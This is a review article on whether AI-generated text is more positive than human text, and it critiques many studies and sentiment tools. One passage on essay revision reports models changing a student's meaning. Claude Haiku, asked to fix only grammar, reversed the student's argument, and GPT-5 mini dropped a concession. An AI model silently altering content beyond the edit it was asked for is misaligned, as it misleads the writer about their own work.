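In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people and eight language model setups to rate 100 short texts. On sentiment, the people agreed well with one another, and the models agreed even more closely. This doesn't show that the models were accurate, since they can all make the same mistake, and many of the 25 texts about sentiment were as plain as "I absolutely love this place!" Agreement on sarcasm was low within both groups. The people also rated emotional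 intensity significantly higher than the models did, so a language model may underrate how intense a text seems to human readers.

*Using natural language processing to analyse text data in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025), a review whose authors include Mohammad and Hartmann, describes a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in choosing between word lists and language models. Word lists can fail on irony, but a researcher can find the words responsible for a score. Language models take account of context, but it is often unclear why they produced a particular rating.

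### Errors that differ between human and machine text

A tool's mistakes distort a comparison of human and generated texts less if they affect both equally, but there is reason to doubt that they do. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* divided each collection into four groups, from the most typical texts to the most unusual, and measured accuracy in each. For financial polarity, the word list's AUC varied across the groups by 12% of its average, while GPT-4o's varied by less than 1%. If generated texts are more typical than human ones, a word list could be more accurate on one than on the other.

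Sandler and colleagues provide some evidence that emotion is easier to recognise in machine text. They trained one classifier for human dialogues and another for GPT-3.5 dialogues to tell whether a dialogue came from a positive or a negative situation. The classifier for human dialogues misclassified 11.2% (2,180 of 19,533), and the one for GPT-3.5 dialogues misclassified 5.8% (1,132). They suggest that the model expressed positive and negative feelings more consistently. Its dialogues were also about five times as long, which gave the classifier more text to use.

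They trained a separate classifier for each group, so the result does not show what errors a single tool would make on both. A direct test would apply the same tool to human and machine texts of equal length and compare its scores with those of readers who did not know the source of each text.

Unequal error rates could create an apparent positivity bias. Suppose 80% of the texts in both groups are positive, and the tool is equally likely to mislabel positive and negative texts. With an error rate of 11.2% on human texts and 5.8% on machine texts, it would label 73.3% of the human texts and 76.5% of the machine texts positive. This 3.2-point gap would be entirely due to measurement error. It would be too small to explain a large difference between people and models, but big enough to be statistically significant in a collection of this size.

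| Tool | Unit scored | Effect of length | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | Listed words and short phrases, averaged | No automatic rise, but short texts vary more | Scores praise or complaints as neutral when the words have no entry |
| VADER | Adjusted word scores, summed | Scores move towards −1 or +1 | Makes a long, mild text look extreme |
| LIWC | Percentage of words in a category, or a Tone percentile | Percentages vary more in short texts, and Tone may be missing | Counts "happy" in "not happy" |
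| NRC lexicon | Words with each emotion or polarity label | Raw counts rise, but shares do not | Treats formal vocabulary as trust |
| Hartmann's classifier | A whole passage | Text beyond the limit needs cutting or splitting | Reduces different positive feelings to joy |

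## Whether generated text is more positive than human text

Most published comparisons find that generated text is more positive than human text, but the gaps range from very large to almost nothing. Some of this variation comes from how researchers set up their comparisons. A prompt can let the model write about a happier subject than the human writer had, or write ten times as much. The human texts may be unusually cheerful or gloomy for their kind. A gap measured with one sentiment tool may also nearly disappear with another. The fairest tests hold constant the topic, the length and, for reviews, the rating, and then score the same texts with more than one tool, but hardly any study does all of this.

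### Reviews

Some of the earliest evidence that generated text is more positive came from reviews, but it is weaker than later citations suggest. Markowitz and colleagues compared ChatGPT with human writers on a total of 1,200 hotel reviews and 900 news headlines, and reported that the generated text was "more affective" in both. Affect covers both positive and negative feelings, so the result is evidence against a shift towards neutrality, but it does not show that the generated text was more positive on average or lacked negative emotion.

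The human hotel reviews came from a collection that Myle Ott and colleagues built in 2011 for research on fake reviews. According to Science News' *In online reviews, patterns in vocabulary can betray deceit*, Ott's team recruited 400 people to each write a fake positive review of a Chicago hotel, and gathered 400 real reviews from TripAdvisor. Half of the human reviews were therefore written to be positive. ChatGPT would have to be very enthusiastic to exceed them, but it could easily seem more positive than a random sample of guests that included disappointed ones. Asking people and the model to write reviews for the same star ratings, then comparing the reviews at each rating, would avoid this problem.

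Another difficulty, raised by film reviews in Russian, is that a model may not express the opinion the researcher asks for. Margolina (2022), in *Controlling impression*, collected about 199,000 reviews from a Russian film site, 75% of which the reviewers had labelled positive. Training on all of them would have tilted the model towards praise, so Margolina kept 20,000 each of the positive, neutral and negative reviews. She then trained ruGPT3Large, a Russian model with an architecture like GPT-2's, to write a review matching a given label.

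The model did best with positive reviews and was less accurate with neutral and negative ones. Margolina lists "sentiment fluctuations" among its common errors. The model could still write harsh reviews, including one that calls the film tedious, gives it three out of ten, and compares the feeling afterwards to being robbed.

The training reviews were balanced, so they don't explain the better results for positive reviews. The model may have acquired a bias towards praise from its original training data, or the software that checked the sentiment may recognise praise more easily. Either would affect a comparison with human reviews. If a researcher pairs generated and human reviews by their intended label, and some of the generated "negative" reviews are lukewarm, the generated set will score as more positive because the model didn't follow the instruction.

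The 2023 study by Margolina and Kolmogorova also used ruGPT3Large, a small model, with special training on reviews. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how a general chatbot would write.

### News

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues gave six base models from 2023 the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles, and had them continue the text for up to 200 tokens. The articles all appeared after the models' release, so the models could not have memorised them. Hartmann's classifier gave each text one of seven labels. The table shows the percentage of texts with each label for the journalists and three of the models. It omits surprise, which was around 3% for all of them.

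| Writer | Joy | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Sadness | All four negative labels | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 8.3 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 36.7 | 52.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.8 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 33.0 | 53.8 |
| Falcon 7B | 8.5 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 32.2 | 56.6 |
| Llama 65B | 9.1 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 33.8 | 53.7 |

All six models produced fewer angry, disgusted and fearful texts than the journalists, but slightly more sad ones. Together, the four negative labels were 3 to 4.5 percentage points less common in the models' texts. The neutral share rose more than joy in every model. The difference was largest for Falcon, where neutral rose by 4.4 points and joy by only 0.2. The news result therefore mainly shows a drop in negative emotions and a small shift towards neutrality, although people often cite it for the extra joy.

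With about 13,000 texts in each group, sampling error alone could easily produce a gap of 0.6 points in joy. Falcon's gain is well within that range, but Mistral's gain of 1.5 points is larger, as is the drop in fear, which was at least 1.5 points for every model.

The journalists also knew the whole story when they wrote their opening paragraphs, while the models had only a headline. A headline about an earthquake may not mention the number of dead, so a model that leaves out the worst details may not have had them. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They argue that people writing from headlines alone would lack the same facts, but that collecting such texts would have cost too much. About a quarter of the articles were reviews, editorials, obituaries and similar pieces rather than news, so the sample also mixes registers.

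Results differ for later chat models. In *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content*, Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro (2026) had three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B, write news in Portuguese. Each prompt described the story, the article's purpose and, where relevant, the evidence it cited. The human articles included both factual and fake news. The researchers scored the human and generated articles with LIWC.

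Positive emotion words were 114 to 133% more common in the models' factual news than in the journalists', and 70 to 79% more common in the models' fake news than in fake news written by people. These increases are relative, and such words are fairly rare. If 2% of a journalist's words expressed positive emotion, an increase of 133% would raise the share to 4.7%.

The results for negative emotion depend on which words are counted. The models used fewer anger words than the human text in all six comparisons, by 15 to 51%, and fewer sadness words in five, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. But LIWC's overall count of negative emotion words was 5 to 44% higher for the models in all six, though none of these differences was significant. Rodrigues and colleagues describe negative emotions as "consistently reduced", which fits their figures for anger and most of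 those for sadness but not the overall count.

Fake news is also an unusual baseline, because people who write it often want to alarm their readers. In fake news, the models used 39 to 46% fewer anxiety words than humans did, but in factual news there was no significant difference.

The two news studies had different results on neutrality. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found that generated texts were slightly more often neutral than human ones, whereas the generated Portuguese articles contained far more emotional language than the journalists' overall, and roughly twice as much in factual news. The type of model may explain this difference, but the studies also differ in language, tool and prompt, so comparing them cannot show whether it does.

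### Academic and medical writing

Academic prose shows one of the clearest gaps in positivity between generated and human text, in a corpus with more controls than most. *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI* (Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown, 2026) describes a parallel corpus of 8,290 human texts and continuations by 12 models, in six registers: academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, speech, and television and film scripts. A model receives about 500 words of a human text and writes the next 500, which the researchers compare with what the human author wrote next.

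*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), which used the original version of the corpus, gives the instruction for chat models. The models had to write exactly 500 words "in the same style, tone, and diction" and were told that the text does not necessarily end there. This last detail matters because a model may add an upbeat conclusion if it treats its text as the end of an article. The design therefore fixes the length and register and largely fixes the topic. Because the instruction also calls for a matching tone, any increase in positivity goes against it.

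The researchers measured emotion with a classifier trained on GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled using 28 categories. The classifier scores each sentence on every category, and a sentence can score high on several, so the percentages below do not add up to 100.

| Academic writing | Neutral | Approval | Admiration | Optimism | Disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
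| Humans | 88.6% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 73.0% | 20.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B (2024) | 71.2% | 21.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 65.5% | 31.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 84.1% | 16.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

All four models were less neutral than the human academics and expressed more approval. They also expressed less disapproval, but the human academics rarely expressed any, so nearly all of the difference comes from added praise. Across all six registers combined, GPT-4o expressed about twice as much approval and admiration as the human writers, and less disapproval and sadness. The gap is therefore wider in academic prose than in the whole corpus, probably because scholars praise sparingly.

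"Approval" here is often closer to a judgement of value than to an emotion. The classifier gave this label both to GPT-4o's claim that a combination of methods "fosters a more nuanced appreciation of the Earth's complex systems" and to a human writer's claim that researchers' moves between countries "may, in turn, have a positive impact" on collaboration. The second claim is much more cautious, so the label can miss differences in how strongly writers express approval. The classifier was also trained on text from Reddit, where approval usually means agreeing with someone, and it may be less reliable on academic prose.

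The human authors again had information that the models lacked, since a scientist halfway through a paper has results to report. Without results, remarks on the importance of an approach are an easy way to fill 500 words, so some of the approval may come from this lack of material. A useful test would be to give a model the paper's results and measure how much of the gap remained.

GPT-5 mini's text was much closer to the human text than GPT-4o's was. It was only 4.5 points less neutral than the human text and expressed slightly less admiration, but still about twice as much approval. Mansfield and colleagues present this as a change between model versions. But GPT-5 mini is also the smaller version of its generation, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a newer model from that of a smaller one.

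Medical texts show a similar pattern with much older technology. *Differentiating ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Medical Texts* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,200 human texts with 8,800 by ChatGPT in each of two genres. In abstracts of medical papers, 20.2% of ChatGPT's texts were positive, compared with 8.2% of the human texts, while 13.7% were negative, compared with 19.6%, and 66.2% were neutral, compared with 72.2%. In radiology reports, 6.5% of ChatGPT's texts were positive, compared with 2.5% of the human texts, and 5.6% were negative, compared with 9.3%. The neutral shares were almost the same, at 87.9% for ChatGPT and 88.3% for humans.

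The radiology reports thus had a higher share of positive texts, a lower share of negative ones and a similar share of neutral ones. This may be partly due to their content. A report of a clear scan sounds more positive than a report of a tumour, so a model that invents healthier patients will produce more positive reports even if it describes each finding as flatly as a radiologist would.

Differences in length cannot explain every result. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, the AI texts were only about five words shorter than the human ones, yet their LIWC Tone scores were higher in both general-interest and science writing. The study found no difference in LIWC's other three summary scores, which measure analytical thinking, authenticity and clout (how confident or high in status a writer sounds).

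### Answers, stories and wordplay

Few studies have scored the same texts with two sentiment tools. *Comparing Human and Machine Generated Text for Sentiment* (Ha and O'Donoghue, 2024) scored four collections from HC3 with VADER and TextBlob. HC3 is a corpus that pairs human answers with ChatGPT answers from around the beginning of 2023. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the human average first and ChatGPT's second. The effect sizes are calculated from the averages and standard deviations in the paper.

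| Collection | Words per answer | VADER | VADER d | TextBlob | TextBlob d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 82, 196 | 0.34, 0.08 | −0.37 | 0.14, 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Finance | 176, 233 | 0.46, 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.10, 0.12 | 0.04 |
| General questions | 31, 356 | 0.11, 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.05, 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Computing topics | 193, 183 | 0.49, 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.05, 0.07 | 0.05 |

All the tools score ChatGPT's text as more positive than human text in three of the four collections and less positive in the fourth, medicine. The gaps are moderate on VADER but tiny on TextBlob.

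Length probably explains some of the disagreement, because VADER's scores become more extreme as a text gets longer. On the general questions, ChatGPT's answers were more than eleven times as long as the human ones, which makes the VADER gap there very hard to interpret. The computing topics are the best test because the answers are nearly the same length. ChatGPT's VADER score is still 0.18 higher on those topics, so length does not explain the whole gap.

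The clearest opposite result is in medicine, where VADER scored ChatGPT's answers as less positive than the human ones. Answers about illness contain words such as "pain" and "infection", which VADER counts as negative whatever the writer's attitude. VADER also adds up word scores, so a long, calm explanation of a disease could score near −1. ChatGPT wrote more than twice as much as the humans, and its VADER scores bunched at both ends of the scale. TextBlob, which averages word scores, found almost no difference. The reversal may well be a product of VADER's formula, but the medical answers do not support a positivity bias.

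Some of the paper's statistics also look doubtful, so its averages are more useful than its significance tests. It reports TextBlob standard deviations of 0.40 to 0.53 for most groups, which is very large for averages over texts of this length, even though it describes most of the same scores as close to neutral. If the true standard deviation were 0.15, a gap of 0.02 would give a d of 0.13 instead of 0.04, which is still small. The paper also gives the same test statistic, −6.9308, for three different collections, which is probably a copying error.

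Ha and O'Donoghue also asked Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, to write a new story analogous to each of 169 short stories from psychology experiments. The generated stories again scored as more positive than the human ones on both VADER and TextBlob. Many generated stories had very high VADER scores, while the human stories' scores were more spread out. On TextBlob, the generated stories were only slightly more positive.

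An analogous story keeps the structure of the original but changes the subject. The model could replace a siege with a village festival, and the new subject would make the sentiment more positive. Ha and O'Donoghue consider this freedom an advantage because it reveals a model's own preferences. That is reasonable for studying what models choose to write about, but it makes the test a poor measure of how they write about a given subject.

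Wordplay gives the writer even more freedom. *Making Sense of “Cozy Chaos”* (Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu, 2026) compared 24 language models with 24 students on eight creative tasks, such as inventing words and completing phrases. For "a sea of", the models' answers included "endless serenity", and the students' included "never ending troubles" and "broken hearts". The models' total LIWC Tone score, which is higher for more positive text, was nearly twice the students'.

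A second tool, a trained classifier, gave a similar result when the researchers used it to rank all 48 participants by how positive their answers were. Models held 12 of the 15 most positive places, and students held 12 of the 15 most negative. If the two groups were equally positive, a split that uneven at the positive end would happen only about 1% of the time.

This is good evidence of a difference between these two groups, but the students may not represent people in general. They were 19 to 25 years old, studied English at university and were not native speakers. Dinu and colleagues describe many of their answers as ironic, and young people trying to be witty in a creativity test may write more negatively than they otherwise would.

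### Conversation and social media

The best evidence against a general positivity bias comes from Sandler and colleagues, who compared 19,533 GPT-3.5 dialogues with the same number of human dialogues. Tone was higher in the GPT-3.5 dialogues, but the shares of positive and negative emotion words were nearly the same. With samples this large, the true difference in either share is unlikely to be more than about one word in a thousand.

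The prompt probably explains much of this. It gave the first chatbot a situation and one of 32 emotions, half of them negative, such as furious, lonely or terrified. The chatbot could hardly avoid expressing negative feelings when its instructions named one. When researchers assign the emotion, a model has less room to differ from people.

The chatbots' dialogues covered the same feelings as the human ones but were more considerate. Words for helping and caring made up 1.75% of the chatbots' dialogues and 0.72% of the human ones. Polite words such as "thank" and "please" were about twice as common in the chatbots' dialogues, and words for conflict were about half as common. These differences may account for part of the chatbots' higher Tone score.

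The gap may be larger when a model only has to respond to someone else's troubles. *When ELIZA meets therapists* found that ChatGPT's replies had more positive sentiment (d = 0.92) and less negative sentiment (d = −1.04) than therapists' replies. Both effects are large but imprecisely estimated. The 95% confidence interval for positive sentiment runs from 0.32, a fairly small effect, to 1.52, a very large one. ChatGPT's replies were also nearly twice as long. Even after adjusting for length, they contained 40% more adjectives, which gives a word-based sentiment tool more words to score.

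Of the three models in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, only OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored well above the human average on VADER. The study's tables mislabel it as GPT-4o, a larger model.

The human texts, which combine tweets from 2013 with interviews of people born between 1890 and 2005, are only roughly comparable to the generated ones. For the interviews, the researchers told the models to speak as an African American man or woman from a particular city and tell their life story without interruption. Real interviewees answer questions, often in short sentences such as "Yeah, I did" that contain little for VADER to score. In the interview texts, sentences averaged about 60 characters for the humans, 68 for Gemma, 73 for Llama and 92 for GPT-4o-mini, and the VADER averages rise in the same order. The tweets do not follow this order, so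 sentence length may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

Many of the generated life stories described poverty, gangs and absent fathers, and the researchers criticise the stories for repeating stereotypes. But hardship often led to pride, escape or a wish to help others. A model can thus write about grim events and still score higher on sentiment than people do, if it keeps turning the story towards hope.

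Replies to Reddit posts offer indirect evidence about newer models. *Who are you, ChatGPT?* (Sotto Porat and Rabinovich, 2025) compared Reddit users' replies with replies to the same posts from six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. The prompt asked for comments of 100 to 300 words that sounded as if different people had written them. A classifier estimated personality traits from the text. The models scored higher than the humans on agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, a trait that involves frequent negative emotions.

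The study controls fairly well for topic and, for most of the models, length, but it doesn't measure sentiment. An agreeable reply can be about something sad, and a writer can sound stable while criticising a product. The pattern also has exceptions. In the paper's example of a post about memory loss after trauma, Claude's reply scored 0.71 for neuroticism and the human reply 0.68. The result is consistent with models from 2025 expressing fewer negative emotions, but it doesn't directly confirm that they do.

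The most dramatic gap comes from one of the weakest designs. Pyreddy and Zaman (2025), in *EmoXpt*, collected 512 tweets about generative AI in the spring of 2023, along with ChatGPT's replies and 429 comments by people. They report that 90% of ChatGPT's replies were positive, compared with 27% of the human comments. There are several reasons to distrust these numbers:

- The comments and replies were not properly paired. About three quarters of the tweets had no human comments at all, while a single tweet had 29.
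- The researchers cleaned the two sets differently, removing words that ChatGPT used often from its replies only. They also removed common function words from both sets, and standard lists of these include "not".
- They did not use a tool that had learned to recognise sentiment. Their program divided the texts into two groups by general similarity, which could just as easily reflect topic or style as positive and negative feeling.

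The human comments also formed only loosely separated groups, so many texts could have been placed in a different group. The gap of 63 percentage points is therefore very weak evidence of a difference in sentiment.

### How the results compare

None of these studies reports sentiment for a model released in 2026. The newest model with emotion scores in these studies is GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, and its scores were closer to the human writers' than those of the older models in the same study. Results from one small model on one type of writing are not enough to show that the bias is fading. The 2025 study of Bangladeshi personas, which included the full GPT-5, still found a clear gap across its seven models.

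The table gives the result of each comparison for all four claims except the one about spread. "Unclear" means that the reported figures are not enough to judge the claim.

| Study and register | Models | Tool | Higher average? | Fewer negative emotions? | Closer to neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markowitz and colleagues, hotel reviews and headlines | ChatGPT | Measure of affect | Unclear | Unclear | No, more emotional |
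| Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, English news | Six base models from 2023 | Hartmann's classifier | Probably, slightly | Yes, except sadness | Yes, slightly |
| Rodrigues and colleagues, Portuguese news | GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B | LIWC | Probably, with many more positive words | Less anger, but no fall overall | No, more emotional |
| Mansfield and colleagues, academic prose | Llama 3 70B, Gemma 2 27B, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini | GoEmotions classifier | Yes, mainly through approval | Less disapproval, from a low level | No, less neutral |
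| Liao and colleagues, medical abstracts | ChatGPT | Sentiment labels | Yes | Fewer negative texts | No, less neutral |
| Liao and colleagues, radiology reports | ChatGPT | Sentiment labels | Yes | Fewer negative texts | Almost no change |
| Ha and O’Donoghue, answers to questions | ChatGPT | VADER and TextBlob | In three collections, but lower in medicine | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ha and O’Donoghue, stories | Llama 2 7B | VADER and TextBlob | Yes, but only slightly on TextBlob | Unclear | Unclear |
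| Dinu and colleagues, wordplay | 24 models | LIWC and a classifier | Yes, on both tools | Probably | Unclear |
| Sandler and colleagues, dialogue | GPT-3.5 | LIWC | Yes for Tone, no for emotion words | No | No |
| *When ELIZA meets therapists*, supportive replies | ChatGPT | Sentiment scores | Yes | Less negative sentiment | Unclear |
| *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, interviews and tweets | Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o-mini | VADER | Clearly for GPT-4o-mini, barely for the others | Generally fewer negative sentences | No, generally less neutral |

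## Tone in rewritten text and on the open web

Many people now use a model to revise their drafts. Rewriting is a useful test of tone because the person has already chosen the subject and the opinion, so the model has less freedom to pick a happier topic. But the result depends on the draft, because moving the tone towards neutral makes an angry tweet more positive and a glowing one less positive.

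### Tweets rephrased by GPT-4

Researchers at Warwick Business School had GPT-4 rephrase 50,000 tweets and scored the sentiment of both versions with VADER. Most of the rephrased tweets were closer to neutral than the originals. Both positive and negative tweets shifted this way, but the negative ones moved further, so the average score rose. The scores also varied less after rephrasing. Ashkan Eshghi, one of the researchers, called the result an "overall shift towards positivity".

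The study first appeared in October 2023, when IT Brief UK covered it in *Warwick study reveals sentiment shifts in text rewritten by AI* (2023). A version focused on tweets about climate change followed in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in February 2025. According to ScienceBlog, rephrasing weakened the emotion regardless of the model or the wording of the instruction.

VADER may exaggerate the effect because capitals and exclamation marks make its scores more extreme. "The service was HORRIBLE!!!" scores −0.73 and "The service was horrible." scores −0.54. Changing only the capitals and punctuation would move this tweet's score 0.19 towards neutral. Readers might also find the tidier version calmer, so the change isn't purely an error, but it provides little evidence of how a model handles the content.

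Models also tone down offensive language, which may explain why the negative tweets moved further. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini paraphrased sentences that experts had labelled as formal or polite, informal, derogatory or taboo, and the experts then labelled the paraphrases. The label stayed the same for 87.1% of the polite sentences, but for only 37.9% of the derogatory ones and 15.6% of the taboo ones. About half of the taboo sentences became merely informal. Praise rarely contains offensive language, so this softening should mostly affect negative text, although people also swear when they are delighted.

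### Student essays revised by people and by models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found a different result with essays. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's.

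The models added both positive and negative words, while the students changed little. Words that the NRC lexicon associates with trust also increased by 17 to 53%, though formal vocabulary may explain part of that. Positive words increased by at most 54% and negative words by at most 38%, so the paper's introduction overstates the change when it describes the use of such language as "roughly doubling". The increases were larger when the models worked without the expert's comments.

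In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 mini softened a negative detail and strengthened a positive claim in the same paragraph. It changed a student's phrase "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber" to "fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber", which is more clinical and leaves out the woman. The student had also conceded that both sides "make valid points" before favouring the cars, but the revision dropped the concession and called further investment "the responsible course".

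In another example, Claude Haiku had instructions to correct only the grammar in a student's writing. The student argued that America was not ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison and no longer supports the student's conclusion. A sentiment score measures only tone, so it can miss a change in meaning. A word list could score these two versions similarly because both mention good and bad sides.

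The same paper reports that heavy use of a language model made essays more neutral in the position they took. In an experiment with 100 people writing about whether money leads to happiness, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users of GPT-4o-mini than among people without a model. An essay can take no side and still be full of emotional words, so this finding doesn't conflict with the increase in emotional language.

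Huber and Niklaus found a small fall in polarity, partly on the same essays. When they asked a version of Llama 3.1 70B to improve each text and showed it examples of human revisions, average polarity fell from 0.132 to 0.114. Polarity dropped by more than 20% in about 46% of the texts and rose by more than 20% in about 27%. Because the originals were mildly positive on average, the revisions were both slightly more negative and slightly closer to neutral.

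The average percentage change in polarity, however, was an increase of 629%. Each text's percentage is its change divided by its original polarity, so a text that starts near zero can produce an enormous percentage. Suppose nine texts fall from 0.10 to 0.08, a drop of 20% each, and a tenth rises from 0.001 to 0.101, an increase of 10,000%. The average percentage change is then +982%, although average polarity has fallen from 0.090 to 0.082. The median change, −20% in this example and −14.6% in the study, describes a typical text much better.

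Reporting changes as percentages may also explain why the German texts in the study appeared to become strongly positive. The German classifier gave the original texts an average probability of only 0.04 of being positive. An increase to 0.08 would double that score but still leave the texts overwhelmingly neutral or negative.

### How a rewrite can flatten and brighten at once

A simple mathematical model can reconcile much of this evidence. Suppose a language model tends towards a tone with a polarity of 0.1, and each rewrite moves a text halfway there.

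| Polarity of the draft | Polarity of the rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

When a language model rewrites strongly positive or strongly negative drafts, both become more neutral, but the negative ones change more, as in the Warwick study. The standard deviation of the sentiment scores halves. The average score rises for a collection of complaints that starts at −0.3 but falls for a collection of cheerful essays that starts at 0.3. A researcher who tested only one of these collections could therefore report either a positivity bias or its opposite for the same model.

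Whether a more positive rewrite shows bias depends on the tone the model was asked for. *ConspEmoLLM-v2* (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite tweets about conspiracy theories, once in a neutral tone and once in a positive one. The researchers then scored the tweets from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The neutral versions scored higher than the originals, and the positive versions higher still. When the source is hostile, a rewrite that is neutral as requested still raises the average score, so calling that increase a bias of the model would be misleading.

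This simple model cannot explain why the essays gained positive and negative words together. For that, the choice of tool matters. Imagine an essay with 3 positive and 2 negative words per 100, and a revision that adds 45% to the positive words and 30% to the negative ones. The essay now has 4.35 positive and 2.6 negative words per 100. Tools would describe the change differently:

- A count of emotional words rises from 5 to about 7 per 100, so the essay looks less neutral.
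- Positive words minus negative words, which is roughly what VADER adds up, rises from 1 to 1.75, so the essay looks clearly more positive.
- The average over the emotional words, with each counting as +1 or −1, rises only from 0.20 to 0.25. TextBlob works in roughly this way, so its score might barely change.

If the draft had 2 positive and 4 negative words per 100, the same percentage increases would lower the difference (positive minus negative) from −2 to −2.3. Adding emotional language to a critical essay can therefore make it more negative even if positive words increase by a larger percentage. So the rise in NRC words is compatible with the small fall in polarity, although differences in the models and prompts may also have contributed.

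### Positive tone on AI-written web pages

Researchers studying the open web have no drafts to compare, so they must first estimate which pages a model helped to write. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, using pages from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of dated copies of websites. The team came from Imperial College London, Stanford University and the Internet Archive.

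The researchers drew 33 monthly samples of web pages from August 2022 to May 2025, and balanced them by features such as date and domain ending so that heavily archived sites would not dominate. For each page, they took the oldest copy and kept the longest paragraph of its main text. They dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or was not in English.

Pangram v3, a commercial detector, then sorted the texts into AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites fell into the AI-generated and AI-assisted groups. To measure tone, the researchers used a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, trained on 124 million tweets to label text as negative, neutral or positive. They gave it only the first 500 characters of each text, roughly 80 words.

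The average positive sentiment score was 0.7042 for AI-generated or AI-assisted sites and 0.3400 for the others. The method counts pages with a positive label, so these figures are probably the shares of positive pages, 70% and 34%. The gap is large, and it comes from text that people published rather than text generated from a researcher's prompts. It fits the claim that AI text is more positive on average, but it doesn't show whether AI pages were less often negative or less often neutral, since either would raise the positive share.

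#### Different sites, different purposes

The AI-written and human-written pages may also differ in purpose. In a hypothetical sample of 50 shop pages and 50 forum pages, 80% of the shop pages and 20% of the forum pages are positive, whoever writes them. If AI writes 40 of the shop pages and 10 of the forum pages, 34 of its 50 pages will be positive (68%). People write the other 10 shop pages and 40 forum pages, of which 16 will be positive (32%). This gap is almost the same as the one in the study, even though authorship has no effect on tone in this example.

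Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages and estimated that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Dolezal and colleagues' 35% is higher partly because it covers only new websites. Visokay, Pan and colleagues found that AI text was more common on .com sites than on .gov or .edu sites. Its share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6% on those with the most.

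The least central sites include many small businesses, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. A roofer's website is meant to make a good impression, so a human copywriter would make it cheerful too. A fairer test would compare roofers' sites that used AI with roofers' sites that didn't. There might well still be a gap, since controlled comparisons often find a positivity bias, but it would probably be smaller than 36 percentage points.

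#### Errors by the detector and the sentiment model

False alarms are unlikely to explain most of the pages flagged as AI-written in the web study. Pangram flagged almost no pages from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, when very few should have been AI-written. In the researchers' own test, it made no errors on texts longer than 50 words. But the test used only 20 human and 20 AI texts in each length range, so it could easily have missed a modest error rate on particular kinds of writing.

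Random detection errors make the groups look more alike and hide part of the true gap, but a detector that tends to mistake cheerful marketing copy for AI text exaggerates the gap. Visokay and colleagues found some reason for concern about the second kind of error. An open version of Pangram produced more false alarms than a rival detector on .com sites, but fewer on .gov and .edu sites. The web study used a different version of Pangram, so this finding suggests a possible error in that study but doesn't prove one.

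A Pew Research Center estimate seems to confirm the 35% figure but is not fully independent. In a July 2026 collection of pages, Pew found signs of AI authorship on 35% of those with publication dates after ChatGPT's release. Pew also used a detector from Pangram, so the two estimates could agree because their detectors share the same weaknesses rather than because both are right.

The sentiment model adds uncertainty. It was trained on tweets, which rarely introduce a family business or list the features of a boiler. It also scored only the opening of longer paragraphs, and openings may be friendlier than the rest. These problems affect both groups, but not necessarily equally.

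### What a correlation over time adds

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web as a whole became more positive as AI text spread. They compared the amount of AI text each month with the share of all pages labelled positive, and found a correlation of 0.56 (p = 0.0003). A straight-line relationship with AI text therefore accounts for about 31% (0.56 squared) of the variation in positivity between months.

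If businesses had merely replaced human copywriters with AI that wrote equally cheerful copy, the gap between the two groups of pages could still appear, but the web as a whole would be no more positive than before. An overall increase suggests that something else changed too. AI may have made the pages more cheerful, or it may have made promotional pages so cheap to produce that people published more of them. The second explanation would also be an effect of AI on the web, but it would not show that a model writes more positively than a person on the same task.

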